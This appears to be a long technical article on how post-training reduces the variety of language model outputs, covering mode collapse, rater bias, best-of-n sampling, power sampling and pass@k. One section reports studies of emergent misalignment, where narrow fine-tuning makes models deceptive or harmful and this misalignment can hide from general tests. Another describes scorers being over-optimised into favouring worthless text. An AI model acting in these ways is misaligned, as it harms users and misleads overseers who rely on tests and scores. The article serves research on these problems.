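GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick a random number that is either 1 or 2. The model earned a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several values of β and different random seeds. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary reward, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which it had preferred from the start. This collapse is stronger than their theory predicts, because the optimum keeps the original odds between 1 and 2. Part of the cause must therefore be how training moves towards the optimum.

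### How maximizing the average reward causes collapse

Without a KL penalty, even the optimum need not preserve the relative odds of correct answers. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that any distribution over correct answers then gets the maximum score. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives a thousand equally often, so the distribution the model ends up with depends entirely on the path training takes.

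Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this path leads to a single answer. They consider a model with one adjustable score per answer, whose probabilities come from the softmax function, and training that follows the exact slope of the average reward. Call an answer's reward minus the current average reward its advantage. Then:

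rate of change of ln [p(A)/p(B)] = p(A) × advantage of A − p(B) × advantage of B

If A and B are equally good, they have the same advantage, but A gets a larger push if it is already more common. This widens A's lead, which makes its next push larger still. The push is multiplied by p(A) because the objective averages over the model's own answers, so common answers count for more.

Suppose a model starts with correct answer A at 50%, correct answer B at 30% and a wrong answer at 20%, so the odds of A over B are 1.7 to 1. Solving the equation gives odds of 1.9 to 1 when the model is 90% correct, 3.8 to 1 at 99%, and 9.5 to 1 at 99.9%. The drift slows as errors disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero, but it never stops. Most of the drift in this example happens after accuracy has almost stopped improving, which is a reason to end training early.

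Sinha and colleagues also trained a model to move through a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. By the end of training, nearly all the model's samples went to the end point with 35 paths. A lack of exploration can't explain this, because the model had found both end points early on.

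Real training also relies on samples, which introduces chance. Lochab and colleagues note that a correct answer with a probability far below 1/K will usually be missing from a batch of K samples. An answer with a 1% probability is missing from 85% of batches of 16. Each time, the rewards for other answers lower its probability further. Even answers that start out equally likely become unequal, because one happens to be sampled more often and training reinforces it. In a small simulation with three correct answers, chance determined which one became dominant.

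Huang and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on its own answers, giving every answer the same reward, and found that sampling noise still lowered the model's entropy. On average, such training leaves each probability almost unchanged, but the random steps around that average reduce entropy. For example, if a model gives two answers 50% each and a random step moves them to 60% and 40%, entropy drops from 0.69 to 0.67 nats, whichever answer gains. The proof requires entropy to be concave over the range of each step, which holds for this example but not necessarily everywhere in a large network. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis in which GRPO, DPO and training on a model's own correct solutions each reduce variety in a different way.

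These results concern a different objective from the one GX-Chen and colleagues studied, so the findings don't conflict. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards its old odds, and with enough training that pull would dominate, but at β = 0.001 it may be too weak to matter within a normal run. Sinha and colleagues' proof that collapse is inevitable covers a model with an independent score for each answer, whereas a language model shares its parameters among all answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that a model trained with RLVR directly from its base kept a median of 94% of the base model's variety, so a real run can stop well short of collapse.

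### Raters prefer familiar text

Preference tuning has a further cause of lost variety, in the judgements themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, and cite psychological research on this tendency. They call it typicality bias, and use the log-probability of a text under a base model as a measure of how typical it is. If raters have this bias, the reward that developers fit to their judgements is

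r(y) = true quality of y + α × ln π_ref(y)

where α measures the strength of the bias. (The full version also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt. It cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(true quality/β) × exp((α/β) × ln π_ref(y))

The last factor equals π_ref(y) to the power α/β, and it combines with the first:

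π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Among answers of equal quality, the model behaves like the reference model at a lower temperature, except that the sharpening applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so odds of 100 to 1 between two equally good jokes become 10,000 to 1. An unbiased reward would have kept them at 100 to 1.

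The bias can also cancel an improvement in quality. In the example of the ordinary, good and excellent answers, treated as three single answers with β = 0.25, the excellent answer reaches 84% when there is no bias. With α = 0.1, it reaches 63%. With α = 0.3, it reaches only 10%, while the ordinary answer stays at 67%. Lowering β gives true quality more weight, but it also raises the exponent.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when Llama 3.1 405B Base measured typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 when GLM 4.5 Base did. Without the bias, chance would produce such a result less than once in 10¹⁴ tries.

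The effect is real in this dataset, but its size is harder to apply to training. The test used log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.006 for the whole answer, so at β = 0.1 the exponent would be 1.06 instead of 6.7. That can still matter, because the log-probabilities of long answers often differ by tens of nats, but it is far from a collapse onto one text. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality, so some of the preference for typical answers may be a preference for clear writing, which developers would want to keep.

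Typicality bias could explain why odds get worse during preference tuning even with perfect optimization. It doesn't apply to RLVR with purely automatic checks, because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

### Narrow examples can change a model's character

The loss in supervised fine-tuning covers only the prompts in the training data. The model's answers to other prompts can also change a lot, depending on how the network generalizes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on answers containing insecure code. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the rate at roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), other researchers produced the effect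 with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), in which they presented nearly the same flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the flaws alone can't be the cause. The course framing changed the kind of person who would write the code.

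The sum over writers from the discussion of prompts shows how this could happen. A model can make flawed code more likely by learning that everyone, including a helpful assistant, writes such code, or by giving more weight to malicious writers. Both lower the training loss, but the second also changes the answers to every other question. Suppose malicious writers have a weight of 2% and write flawed code 90% of the time, while all others do so 1% of the time. To produce flawed code 80% of the time by changing only the writers' weights, the model would have to raise the malicious writers' weight to 89%. The measured rates of misalignment are lower than that, so real models probably change in both ways. The security course examples require no such shift, because a helpful teacher would also write flawed code for the course.

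This is the idea behind the persona selection model, an account of post-training that several of the 2026 papers discuss. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many characters, and later training reinforces some of them over others. On this account, emergent misalignment is a shift from the assistant towards malicious, subversive or sarcastic characters, as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes it.

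Experiments on the networks' internal activations support the account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after such fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks activations into separate features. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening single features by hand made up to 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

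*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar test on a small set of directions in the activations that exist before any fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model with no fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%. Fine-tuning on each of four unrelated kinds of harmful data used the same directions. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that training produces a broad change because the optimizer finds it more easily than one confined to a single subject.

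Describing emergent misalignment as one character replacing another oversimplifies it. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that some models produced harmful answers at high rates while describing themselves as aligned AI systems and rejecting their own harmful outputs. Whether a model did this depended on the subject of its fine-tuning data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that, in addition to the shift in weights, the model's whole representation of characters breaks down. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, removing the harmful direction helped when the persona was a shortcut to a covert task, but made matters worse when the harm was overt and the model's solution was spread more widely.

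People choosing training examples should consider who would write them, as well as whether each answer is acceptable. Testing the model afterwards can miss misalignment that the examples cause. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in harmless data, or fine-tuning on it later, hid this misalignment from general tests, but it reappeared when a prompt resembled the original training examples.

### Unwanted answers keep some probability

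The formula for π\* multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a positive number, so any answer that model could give, however unwanted, keeps a probability above zero at the optimum. This includes a villain's answers when post-training favours an assistant.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this property and presents it as a guarantee against mode collapse, but the property guarantees very little variety. The second-best answer in the example with e¹⁰⁰ also has a probability above zero, yet nobody will ever sample it.

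The property matters more for safety, because a widely used model produces many answers. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's answers to some request are harmful, and that their reward is 10 × β lower than that of the other answers. At the optimum, about 1 answer in 2.2 million is harmful. A service that handled 100 million such requests a day would still give about 46 harmful answers each day.

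The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so a prompt that makes harmful text likely in the reference model undoes part of the training. With the same difference in reward, a prompt that raises the reference model's harmful share to 50% leaves about 1 harmful answer in 22,000, and one that raises it to 99% leaves about 1 in 220. Lower rewards for harmful answers or a smaller β reduce these shares, but never to zero, so a developer who needs a firm guarantee has to check the answers after the model produces them.

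## Drawing many samples and keeping the best

A user who can't retrain a model can draw many answers to the same question and keep one. If each try succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that 64 tries all fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so at least one succeeds about 96% of the time. The user still has to recognize a successful answer, which is usually the hard part.

### How far the best of n moves from the model

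In best-of-n, software draws n answers, a scorer rates them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. An answer's percentile is the share of the model's output that scores lower. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws lands below percentile v only if all n draws do, which has probability vⁿ. The best draw's percentile therefore has density n × v^(n−1) and average n/(n + 1). For n = 16, the average is 16/17, or about the 94th percentile.

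The density also gives the KL divergence from the original model. Selection multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile v by n × v^(n−1), and the divergence is the average logarithm of that multiplier over the selected answers. This equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln v, which is −1/n, so

KL divergence of best-of-n from the model ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the limit on the KL divergence from the original model is ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound and gives a tighter one for cases where single answers have substantial probability. If a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of n samples doesn't change its output distribution, so the divergence is zero.

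| Draws | Average percentile of the best | Largest possible KL divergence (nats) | At least one success, at 5% per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 80 | 0.64 | 19% |
| 16 | 94 | 1.84 | 56% |
| 64 | 98 | 3.17 | 96% |
| 256 | 99.6 | 4.55 | over 99.99% |

The model in the earlier example gives ordinary answers 90% of the time, good ones 9% and excellent ones 1%, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The best of 16 samples is ordinary 19% of the time, good 67% and excellent 15%, for an average reward of 0.96. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would average 1.07 at its optimum for the same divergence from the model, so best-of-n is nearly as efficient. Large divergences require many draws, though, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws for every question, whereas a trained model needs one.

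### When the scorer is wrong

Increasing n helps only as long as the answers the scorer rates highest are good. Suppose, as before, that 1 answer in 10,000 is odd, worthless text that the scorer mistakenly rates at 4. Such an answer will almost never appear in a single draw, but is almost certain to appear once n is large enough.

| Draws | Excellent answer chosen | Odd text chosen | Average true quality |
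|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.11 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.2% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 1.62 |
| 400 | 94% | 4% | 1.90 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

The scorer's average rises with every row of this table, so a developer who watches only the score will not notice the decline after about 400 draws. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

The model's own probabilities can serve as the score. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) drew several answers to each problem from the base model Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.25 and kept the one with the highest total log-probability. This solved 62.6% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 63.1% for a single draw at the same temperature. Selection didn't improve accuracy, probably because the total favours short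 answers. Keeping the answer with the highest average log-probability per token instead raised accuracy to 67.2%.

Talwar and colleagues then trained the same model to favour probable answers far more strongly than choosing from a handful of draws can. Its answers became too short to be useful. The weaker searches had avoided this only because they optimised the score badly. The experiment used training instead of a larger n, and its scorer was a fixed formula, so the results don't show the n at which a particular reward model starts to favour bad answers. Developers have to find that point by checking the selected answers at several values of n against people's judgements or a test that the scorer doesn't use.

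### Letting the answers vote

Majority voting needs no scorer. Software draws many responses, ignores their reasoning and returns the most common final answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote among 15 draws is right 79% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right 98% of the time. If the model picks the right one 40% of the time, those figures fall to 21% and 2%.

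When a model favours a wrong answer, voting makes it give that answer even more often, as a low temperature does. But voting adds up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer, so an answer can win even if each line behind it is improbable. Voting doesn't work for essays or stories, where no two answers match.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much a vote recovers. They compared the base model Qwen3-4B with a version they had trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO), using 120 problems from the AIME, an American contest for strong school students. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

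| Model | One try | Vote among 16 tries | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.0 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| Trained | 19.3 | 25.8 | 40.0 |

The base model's 16 answers included a correct one for 30% of the problems, but the vote selected it for little more than half of these. For the rest of that 30%, a wrong answer was at least as common, and only a checker could have picked out the right one. Even with the vote, the base model scored slightly lower than the trained model did with a single try.

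### Sharpening whole answers

Temperature works on single tokens, but it is also possible to sharpen the probabilities of whole answers:

new probability of y = p(y)^α ÷ (the sum of p(y)^α over all answers), with α greater than 1

This is called the power distribution. It can favour the opposite answer from sampling at a temperature of 1/α, although many people assume the two are the same. In the earlier example, a text starts with opening A 60% of the time and opening B 40% of the time. If A has six equally likely endings instead of ten, each complete text that starts with A has a probability of 10%, while the only text that starts with B has 40%.

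| Method | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged probabilities | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Whole answers squared | 27% | 73% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Whole answers to the fourth power | 2% | 98% |

At temperature 0.5, the software squares 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.36 and 0.16, which favors A. Squaring whole answers instead gives 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for A and 0.16 for B, which favors B. Karan and Du explain in *Reasoning with Sampling* that a low temperature averages all the future paths and then sharpens, while the power distribution sharpens the paths first. They expect the power distribution to help with reasoning, where a step may look likely only because it has many continuations, even if none of them is convincing.

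Suppose instead that A and B are final results and the endings are six ways of deriving A. A majority vote then picks A, while the power distribution picks B. Which choice is better depends on whether right answers tend to have many derivations or one strong one. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Yang and others, which found that sharpening can lower the accuracy of a majority vote.

Talwar and colleagues point out that the power distribution is also the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if the reward is proportional to the log-probability of the answer under the reference model. Sharpening therefore uses no information from outside the model, and it can only help where the model already tends to assign correct answers higher probability than wrong ones.

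### Accepting and rejecting drafts

Nobody can sample directly from the power distribution, because the sum in its formula runs over every possible answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953 that needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two texts, in which the sum cancels. Their version works as follows:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
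2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Keep the new version with the probability given below. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block, up to 3,072 tokens in all.

The chance of accepting a new version is 1 or the following ratio, whichever is smaller:

[p(new)^α × q(old given new)] ÷ [p(old)^α × q(new given old)]

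Here q is the probability of proposing one version when starting from the other. Dividing by q stops the sampler from favouring texts merely because it proposes them often.

In the example with two openings, suppose α = 2 and the software always rewrites the whole text using the base model's probabilities. The ratio then reduces to p(new)/p(old). From any text that starts with A, the software always accepts a move to B, because 0.4/0.1 is more than 1. From B, it accepts a move to a particular A text 25% of the time. Moves in the two directions balance when B has 73% of the probability, as in the table.

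For a 679-token answer, the average length on MATH500, the method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiplier is proportional to length, so at the same settings a text ten times as long would need about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Faster versions soon followed. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many drafts in parallel and reports similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites mainly from points where the next token is uncertain, which speeds up the original method by up to 12.6 times.

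Karan and Du compared power sampling at α = 4 with models trained by GRPO on mathematics problems. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA tests science. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | Unmodified sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
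| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming, without any further training. But a low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math gained on MATH500. The most striking lead, 60 points on HumanEval, is over a version of Phi-3.5-mini that had become worse at programming while being trained on mathematics.

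### What the sharpening contributes

Talwar and colleagues doubt that these samplers reach the power distribution. With α = 4, the accept-or-reject method mostly acted as a hill climber, accepting a new version if it was more probable and otherwise keeping the current one. Parallel drafts did no better. After 64 tokens, the weight was concentrated in the equivalent of only about eight of the 64 drafts, and the drafts that remained at the end came from just six beginnings.

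They therefore tried a cruder method that doesn't try to sample from the power distribution. It writes 16 drafts at once and, after every 64 tokens, replaces the other 12 with copies of the four most probable. On MATH500 it scored 70.0% with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, against 70.6% for Power-SMC. On GPQA, keeping the draft with the best average log-probability did slightly better than Power-SMC for all three models tested, but the differences were under one percentage point, so it is safer to treat the two methods as tied.

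Talwar and colleagues also trained models towards the power distribution itself, with results that depended on the model. The post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, better than with any other method they tried. Phi-3.5-mini did worse in mathematics than with Power-SMC, and the Qwen base model collapsed into short answers. Much of the benefit comes from picking probable drafts, and the power distribution does not seem to be a good target in itself.

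The accept-or-reject method also has limits on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the AIME with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it solved 9.6% of the 2024 problems, while greedy decoding solved 16.7% and the trained model solved 23.1%. On the 2025 problems, it did about as well as greedy decoding. Answers that broke down into repetition became twice as common.

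In Zhang and colleagues' three pairs of models, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the improvement from reinforcement learning on MATH500. Karan and Du's figures for Qwen2.5-Math imply 87%. Part of the gap arises because Zhang and colleagues measured the improvement from a base model sampled at temperature 0.6. Karan and Du's result drops to 61% when measured from the low-temperature score. Stronger training and different models may explain the rest.

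### Measuring what a model can solve at all

If power sampling had fully matched GRPO, that would have suggested that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing answers more likely. A more direct test of this uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@k assumes a perfect checker, so no method of choosing among the k answers can do better.

Testers estimate it by drawing n answers, with n at least k, and counting the c correct ones:

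pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong answers) ÷ (ways to choose k of all n answers)

With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Using the observed success rate of 20% directly gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, or 67%, but estimates made this way are too low on average.

The ranking of two models by average pass@k can reverse as k increases. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each try, and another always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model leads by 30% to 10% with one try, but the first leads by 81% to 30% with 16.

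Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such reversals in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained by RLVR did better than their base models with few tries, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of tries and usually overtook them. With 128 tries at Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version.

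Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B. The figures are percentages of 821 competition problems that were not in the training data.

| Training steps | One try | At least one of 256 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 steps, the model had made most of its progress on single tries, and its score with 256 tries had barely fallen. The next 300 steps raised the single-try score by 3 more points and lowered the 256-try score by 4. Five other reinforcement learning methods also finished within about two points of the base model at 256 tries, some above it and some below. These figures clearly show that prolonged training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, but they are weaker evidence that training must always do so.

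Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 made the model worse when it had 128 tries. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped a little, but the base model still did better.

A distilled model, by contrast, beat its base model at every k. It had learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. So pass@k can detect newly acquired abilities.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. But in a group of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model didn't. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, but Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

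To establish this conclusion, such lists would have to cover many more problems and use enough tries to distinguish a low success rate from zero. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The averages can't settle the question, because if a model learned to solve ten new problems but could no longer solve fifteen old ones, its average would simply fall.

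### Lucky guesses

Critics have objected that a large k rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 23% of the problems within 256 tries and 64% within 1,024, the number Yue and colleagues used for this contest. Guessing may also help base models more than trained ones. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model produced an average of 9.4 different results in 16 tries at a problem, and the trained model produced 8.0.

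Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. On the AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess. Of the 6 hard problems they could judge, the base model produced a sound derivation for 5 and the trained model for 4. The results followed the same pattern in programming, where an answer must pass a series of tests.

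So guessing doesn't explain the whole effect, but the hand checks cover very few contest problems, where the dispute is sharpest. To confirm the objection, someone would have to count only sound derivations at large k and find that the base model's lead disappears. If the derivations were formal proofs, software could check every step without human readers.

### Longer training and unsolved problems

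Others reply that Yue and colleagues stopped too soon or trained in the wrong way. They cite ProRL, which combines many more training steps with a wide range of tasks and regular resets of the reference model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with reinforcement learning, describes a developer who canceled a long run after a test on 30 problems. With 64 tries per problem, the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, including none of the 10 that the base model had missed. The report notes that it tested ordinary RLVR, not ProRL.

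Extending ordinary training probably won't work, given the losses between 150 and 450 steps. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, attribute the trouble to GRPO gradually eliminating words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which open new lines of reasoning. Protecting these words let them train for 3,000 steps without a collapse. To answer Yue and colleagues, though, a model trained this long would need more than higher accuracy. It would have to stay ahead of the base model at the largest k that anyone can run, and solve specific, named problems that the base model misses at the same k.

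But RLVR learns from correct answers, so a problem that the model never solves gives it nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and proposes overcoming the obstacle with a curriculum, a planned order of training problems.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that ordinary RLVR can make new problems solvable. It tracked each problem separately and found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable during training, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. When training used only problems with no success in eight tries, the model beat its base at 256 tries on two difficult tests. Training on problems the model already solved more often tended to lower that result. On this account, the average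 falls because training continues on problems the model can already solve, which hides its gains on others.

Eight failed tries are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it will fail eight times in a row 92% of the time, but it will very probably succeed at least once in 256 tries. Problems that the trained model solves and the base model doesn't, with 256 tries each, are better evidence that training helped, but some would turn up by chance even if training had changed nothing. A second set of 256 answers from the base model would show how many, and the gain from training would have to exceed that number.

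*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RLVR helps on problems where the model's most common answer is correct, and does harm where the model sometimes produces the correct answer but a wrong one is more common. Repeated sampling is most useful on this second group of problems. The paper recommends that developers report how many problems the base model solved and the trained model lost, because a single final score hides this number.

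### What counts as a new answer

Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. A language model gives every text some probability, so in principle it could produce any answer. Suppose a proof takes 20 correct decisions and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million tries. If training raises the chance of getting each decision right to 90%, the model will complete the proof about 12% of the time. The training only made likely choices more likely, but without it the model would in practice almost never produce the proof.

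Zhang and colleagues looked for such decisions by letting the base model write and replacing its most likely token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised single-try accuracy on the AIME from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90% of the improvement from training. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of that improvement. The trained model also writes "Wait" about six times per answer, but forcing the base model to write it by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%. The placement of such a word evidently matters, as do many less conspicuous choices.

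They then drew up to 512 answers per problem. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | One try | 16 tries | 64 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Base with borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The trained model no longer leads the base model at 256 tries, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But when the trained model's decisions were inserted into the base model's more varied text, the combination solved more problems than the trained model alone, by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its 5.9-point lead over the base model could still be chance (95% interval −0.3 to 10.7). Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer solved only 61.5%, so the gain depends on mixing within an answer.

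This suggests that a trained model can contain useful knowledge that its own pass@k doesn't reflect, because its samples have also become less varied. It doesn't show that training created that knowledge. To show that, the lead over the base model would have to hold up with more problems and with checked derivations. The base model would also have to fail when given the same computing time, since borrowing runs both models at every token.

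*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the networks' internals and concludes that RLVR changes the distribution of outputs but not the internal representation of arithmetic errors. This supports Yue and colleagues for arithmetic. Their wider argument would need the same result in a model that demonstrably solves problems its base can't, and for more than one kind of error.

The choice of model can determine the result of such experiments. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) rejected one model because it lacked the basic skills for the task, and another because it reached 97.8% after only 20 steps of training. A model that is too weak produces no successes for reinforcement learning to reward, while one that is too strong has little room to improve. A fair test needs problems that the base model almost never solves in full, even though it can do the separate steps.

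## Measuring how much variety post-training removed

To measure how much variety post-training removed, researchers give a base model and its post-trained version the same prompts, draw several answers from each, and compare how much each model's answers differ from one another. The result depends on how they define a difference, because two answers can give the same advice in different words or opposite advice in nearly the same words.

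### Four measures of variety

Karouzos and colleagues used four measures in their study of the Olmo 3 models. The table applies simplified versions of them to pairs of short answers. Each pair contains "Coffee is safe for most adults" and one other sentence. The values in the word-pair column are counted from the sentences, while those in the other columns are based on similarities that are assumed but plausible.

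| Other answer | Distinct word pairs | Embedding distance | Logical diversity | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most grown-ups can drink coffee without harm" | 100% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.22 |
| "Coffee harms most adults" | 88% | 0.10 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| "Coffee costs more this year" | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

Counting distinct word sequences measures variety of wording. "Coffee harms most adults" shares the pair "most adults" with the original sentence, so 7 of the 8 word pairs in the two sentences are distinct. Longer texts contain more repetition by chance. If words are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, a text of 100 words will contain about 95 different ones, but a text of 1,000 words only about 632. Karouzos and colleagues therefore divide the number of distinct sequences by the number expected from random drawing, and average the results for sequences of one to five tokens.

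An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The embedding distance is 1 minus this similarity, averaged over all pairs of answers. Embeddings depend strongly on a text's subject, so a claim and its denial can be as close as two paraphrases.

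Logical diversity comes from a classifier that estimates the probability that one sentence implies another and the probability that it contradicts it. For each pair of answers, the measure is

1 − P(implies) + P(contradicts)

averaged over both directions. It is near 0 for paraphrases, 1 for unrelated claims and up to 2 for contradictions. The classifier learned from single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues match the first sentence of one answer with the first of the other, and so on. Two answers that make the same points in a different order can therefore look unrelated.

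The Vendi Score converts embedding similarities into an effective number of different answers. For two answers with cosine similarity c, the score is e raised to the entropy of the weights (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. It is 1 for identical answers, whose weights are 1 and 0, and 2 for unrelated answers, whose weights are equal. For more than two answers, the weights are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of answers.

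A Vendi Score near 2 can come from two distinct ideas or from small variations on one. Sixteen answers in two equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated across groups, score exactly 2. Sixteen versions of one answer, each at a distance of 0.12 from every other, score 1.9. The average embedding distance distinguishes the two cases, because it is 0.53 in the first and 0.12 in the second.

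### Varied wording, similar content

The measures can move in opposite directions. When Karouzos and colleagues asked models for stories, the adjusted count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the post-trained Think model, but the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi Score from 6.9 to 2.6. Someone who counted only word sequences would conclude that post-training had more than tripled the variety of the stories.

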